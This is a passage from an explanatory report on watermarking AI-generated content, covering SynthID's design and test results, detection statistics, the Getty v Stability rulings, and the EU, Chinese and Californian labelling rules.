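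A provider can also guard against false accusations by checking its records. If a forged picture points to a customer, the provider can see whether her account ever requested anything like it. This check is simple, but it requires storing what people generate.

### In court

There seems to be no published ruling on whether a hidden watermark proves who made an AI-generated picture or who owns the model behind it. The nearest cases concern visible marks. Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, sued Stability AI after Stable Diffusion produced pictures with distorted copies of Getty's watermark. In November 2025, the High Court in London found trade mark infringement in a few instances. According to Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025), the findings depended on the model version, how people accessed it and the type of watermark. One copy read "imaiges", and CMS's *Getty Images v Stability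 AI* reports that because of the extra letter, the judge did not find the marks identical but considered them highly similar.

A federal court in California has also allowed Getty's trade mark claims to go ahead, according to LexBlog's *Northern District of California Allows Trademark Claims Against AI to Proceed* (2026). Stability AI had argued that the marks were unintended by-products of training. A developer could give the same explanation for a hidden mark, since a model may reproduce a signal from its training pictures that the developer didn't know about.

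Hidden marks would be harder to assess as evidence than visible ones, because a judge can see a misspelled logo but needs an expert to interpret a string of bits. Tamim and Khan (2026) conclude in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* that current watermark evidence does not meet forensic needs. Their study covers text from language models, so its conclusion may not hold for images, but the forgery results give an opposing lawyer ample grounds to challenge a hidden mark.

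## In use and in law, 2025 to 2026

Companies already add hidden marks to billions of generated pictures, though courts have yet to rule on them. Since August 2026, European law has required machine-readable marks on most generated pictures. Both the companies' marks and the legal requirement serve mainly to show whether a picture is artificial, and much less to show who made it or who owns the model.

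### SynthID, the largest deployment

Google announced SynthID in August 2023 and now adds it to all the pictures its models generate. A separate network marks each finished picture. Gowal and colleagues describe the training in outline. An encoder f marks a picture x, a random edit τ alters the result, and a detector g answers +1 for marked or −1 for unmarked. Training looks for the encoder and detector that minimise

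E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here ℓ penalises wrong answers, d measures the visible difference between the two pictures, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The second term trains the detector to recognise unmarked pictures, which the Stable Signature and AquaLoRA detectors were not trained to do.

To set the detection threshold without assuming that bits behave like coin tosses, Gowal and colleagues favour a method based on counting. They set aside n unmarked pictures, score them with the detector, and compute for a new picture x

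p(x) = (1 + number of those pictures that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new picture, p is 0.0005. A detector that reports a watermark only when p is 0.001 or less has a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, provided that the pictures people submit resemble the ones set aside. With n unmarked pictures, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in a million requires at least 999,999 of them. If a second set, of marked pictures, is also available, the detector can return no answer when a score is ambiguous.

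Google keeps its encoder and detector private. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks impractical at scale for someone with only black-box access. To prevent forgery, they train the encoder to make each pattern depend on its picture, much as Souček and colleagues recommend. They also explored storing a compact description of every generated picture, so that a copied mark would count only if the picture matched a stored description. False matches become more common as such a database grows, so a company would have to delete old entries.

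Google can update its detector at any time, but it cannot easily repair the marks in pictures already in circulation, which keep any weaknesses of the earlier encoder that made them.

The main text of the SynthID report leaves out the networks' architecture and the success rates of the removal and forgery attacks it discusses. Withholding these details makes it harder for an attacker to build a copy of the detector to practise on, but outsiders then have to rely on Google's claims about how well SynthID resists attack.

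### Google's own tests

The published results are for SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners. It hides 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel picture. Gowal and colleagues compared it with seven other watermarks that a separate program adds to finished pictures, using 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit. The table shows true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%. "Random" edits have a strength drawn at random from a range, and "worst" edits use the most severe setting.

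| Edits | SynthID-O | Watermark Anything | Video Seal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, random | 99.98% | 90.6% | 88.8% | 72.5% |
| All, worst | 99.72% | 83.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| Rotation, cropping and similar, worst | 99.97% | 76.0% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Several edits combined, worst | 98.06% | 56.0% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

The message was somewhat less robust than the mark. Under the worst combined edits, bit accuracy was 89.5%, so about 14 of the 136 bits were wrong.

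SynthID-O also did best on image quality. Raters looked for flaws in 1,000 generated pictures, with and without each mark, and gave 10,000 ratings per scheme. StegaStamp added the most visible flaws. TrustMark and an early version of Video Seal did well on automatic measures but poorly with the raters, which supports Gowal and colleagues' decision to leave the final judgement to people.

These are excellent results, but Google chose the edits and trains SynthID on a wide range of them, so rivals with narrower training started at a disadvantage. None of the 30 edits redraws the picture with a generative model, the attack that does the most damage to marks of this kind. Gowal and colleagues say they made SynthID robust to weak forms of regeneration, such as passing a picture through a VAE, but they give no figures for stronger ones.

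There are few independent tests of SynthID. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo reported that their removal program, UnMarker, erased SynthID from most of the pictures they tried, but Google disputed their success rate. Other marks added after generation have fared poorly against redrawing, so SynthID is unlikely to withstand every determined attempt to remove it.

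### A detector open to everyone

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Selected journalists and researchers had been testing it since 2025. Anyone who signs in can upload a picture, video or sound file (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Apple is to follow "soon" (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*).

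Gowal and colleagues reported in October 2025 that Google's SynthID had marked over ten billion pictures and video frames. By May 2026, Google was reporting more than 100 billion pictures and videos, and gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) puts the total in October at over 180 billion. If the last two figures count the same things, SynthID marked more than half a billion items a day over the summer.

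Google also says that people make a million verification requests a day, or about one for every 570 new marked items. Gowal and colleagues had expected detection to run far more often than marking. Google's count may leave out automatic scans by platforms, but it suggests that few people check the pictures they see.

Opening the detector also helps attackers, because anyone can now alter a marked picture and check whether the mark is still detectable. Entrants in the 2024 removal contest had similar feedback. Google limits daily use and forbids automated checking, which slows these attacks without stopping them. The limits also hinder fact-checkers who need to examine thousands of pictures.

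### What "not detected" leaves open

The site gives one of two answers for a picture. "Watermark detected" means that a model using SynthID probably generated or edited it. However, someone may have used Google's tools to retouch a real photograph, or copied the mark from another picture. Google also acknowledges very rare false alarms. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, therefore goes too far in writing that a mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file.

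"Watermark not detected" is much weaker evidence. The picture may come from a generator that didn't use SynthID at the time, or heavy editing or compression may have destroyed the mark. Google advises people to upload the best copy they can find and to look for other evidence. Gowal and colleagues add that a company may choose not to mark certain pictures, such as those of nearly uniform colour, because the mark would show.

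Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 suspicious pictures, half of them artificial. If 60% of the artificial ones come from generators that use SynthID, and the detector finds 95% of those, it identifies 285 pictures. Of the 715 it doesn't flag, 215 are artificial, so a negative result lowers the probability that a picture is artificial from 50% to 30%. That is useful but far from proof that the picture is real. A negative result is even weaker evidence when the picture comes from someone who wants to deceive, because they can choose a generator that adds no mark.

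Rijo points out that Google hasn't published accuracy rates for the public site. If the site's false positive rate were 0.1%, the rate used in the tests of SynthID-O, a million daily checks of unmarked files would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day.

### How many generators add a mark

In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 of the most widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their pictures adequately. Their audit dates from March 2025, well before European law required marks, so the share has probably risen since.

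A more recent but indirect sign is the list of companies that have signed the EU's code of practice on marking. The European Commission (2026) counts 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX.1. Midjourney and Stability AI, two makers of popular image generators, were not on the list. Signing is voluntary, and a company can comply with the law in other ways, so the list can't replace an audit of the pictures.

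### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate pictures, sound, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Providers are the companies that develop an AI system and put it on the market under their own name. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Article 50(4) separately requires organisations that publish deepfakes to label them visibly.

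The rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement, according to the European Commission's page on its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Providers don't have to mark pictures their systems made before August, so unmarked older pictures will remain common. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

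According to Stephenson Harwood, the Commission's guidelines exclude from the duty standard editing that doesn't change a picture's substance and output that stays within an organisation's closed system. The first exception is somewhat open to dispute, since an image model may redraw a whole photograph even for a small edit.

The law doesn't require a mark that identifies the user. PPC Land (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, marking should show how a picture was made, not who made it, so providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. A company can therefore comply by putting the same message in all its pictures. If it gives each user a separate message, as WaDiff does, it needs another legal basis for handling the creator's information.

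### Two layers of marking and a free detector

The voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives providers a recognised way to comply. In July, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate, but Reed Smith (2026) notes that following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

For pictures, the code requires at least two layers, because no single technique meets all four of the law's standards. The first is digitally signed metadata, with a time-stamp where possible. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, takes this to mean C2PA, although the code doesn't name it. The second is an invisible watermark. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists one exception that applies to pictures, for generators built into a closed physical product. The final code makes it optional for providers to keep logs or compact descriptions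 of what they generate.

The two layers complement each other, because the watermark usually survives a screenshot and the signature is hard to forge. OpenAI already combines C2PA with SynthID, according to Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Redrawing a picture can remove both layers, but if the service that redraws it also follows the code, it has to mark the result itself. Signatories also promise not to remove existing metadata intentionally or to market tools for defeating marks.

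The code sets no common test of robustness. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that widely accepted benchmarks don't exist yet, so providers will at first rely on their own. This is a serious gap, because a provider could make almost any watermark look robust by leaving out the edits that defeat it. In the comparisons of Gaussian Shading and Stable Signature, the choice of edits alone reversed the ranking.

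Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, normally for free. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if detection is expensive. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers always get free, unlimited access. Google has signed the code, so it will presumably have to give these groups less restricted access than its public website allows.

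At present, someone who wants to know whether a picture is artificial may have to try one company's detector after another. This is slow and raises the chance of a false alarm. If 50 detectors each have a false positive rate of 0.1% and err independently, nearly 5% of unmarked pictures will set off at least one.

Signatories have to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. The options Freshfields describes include a standard interface that sends a picture to the right detector, a detector shared by several companies, and a publicly readable "signpost" in the picture that shows which detector to use. A signpost would avoid most of the unnecessary checks, but if it is a watermark, attackers can study its public detector and learn to erase or forge it. An earlier draft of the code would have made a publicly readable watermark compulsory, but the final version leaves it as one of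 several options.

### Text

A watermark in text biases the choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing a token (a word or part of one) from a list of probabilities. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is divided into two halves, and the program makes tokens from one half slightly more likely. A detector with the key counts the tokens from the favoured half. If the bias raises their share from 50% to 60%, a text of 200 tokens contains about 120 of them. An unmarked text would contain at least that many by chance about once in 350 cases. For 800 tokens with the same 60% share, the chance falls to roughly one in 100 million. The code therefore exempts texts of under 200 tokens and, according to PPC Land, lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts because the results are less reliable. Predictable passages,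 such as well-known quotations, are hard to mark because the program has few words to choose from. Rewording a text can remove its watermark.

### China and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. Services must add visible labels to content that could mislead the public. They must also put an implicit label in the file's metadata that contains the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage hidden watermarks but don't require them. They also give platforms a role that the EU leaves largely to providers and publishers. Platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata and tell viewers when it indicates that a file is artificial. Because metadata is easily lost, platforms must also label files as suspected AI content when they find other traces of generation.

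California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Providers must offer a free detection tool and include a hidden disclosure in the pictures, video and sound their systems create. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the law's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules.

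A simple "made by AI" signal would satisfy the EU but not California, which requires four items of information, including a name and a time. These take up much of a 48-bit message, but a watermark can instead carry a short identifier that points to the full record in a database.

### How the rules reach published weights

The EU requires providers of AI systems to mark their output, but the Commission says that providers of models have no such duty. Its guidelines apply the same distinction to open-source releases. Reed Smith explains that a complete open-source system has to mark its output, but a component such as a model on its own does not. A developer can therefore publish the weights of an image generator without any watermark, but a company that builds a public website around those weights becomes the provider of an AI system and has to mark the pictures.

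The first draft of the code, from December 2025, recommended that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, argued that the second draft's requirements for such models needed strengthening. The final code instead softened the requirements for model-level marking.

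There may have been good technical reasons for this. A strict duty would have required developers to guarantee that a mark survives a determined user's attempts to remove it, and no published method has reliably achieved that.

Marks in weights can still help companies that build on published models. The guidelines let such a company rely on marking the model's developer has built in, but Stephenson Harwood notes that the company must show that the marking works. A company that retrains the model on its own pictures, merges it with another or replaces the decoder would have to test the mark again. If the mark has weakened, adding a new one to the finished pictures is probably easier than repairing the one in the weights.

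The rules have least effect on someone who downloads a model that doesn't watermark its images and runs it at home. She isn't putting a system on the market, so she isn't a provider. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the labelling duty generally doesn't apply to her either. Her pictures can circulate without a watermark, and a detector will correctly find none.

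Under California's amendment, from 1 January 2027, websites that offer the weights or source code of generators for download may not knowingly make available a system that fails to add the required disclosures. This could affect sites such as Civitai and give developers a reason to put marks in the weights. The effect will largely depend on whether a watermark that users can easily remove or switch off satisfies the law. Sites outside California's reach could continue to offer unmarked models, and people will still have the copies they've already downloaded.
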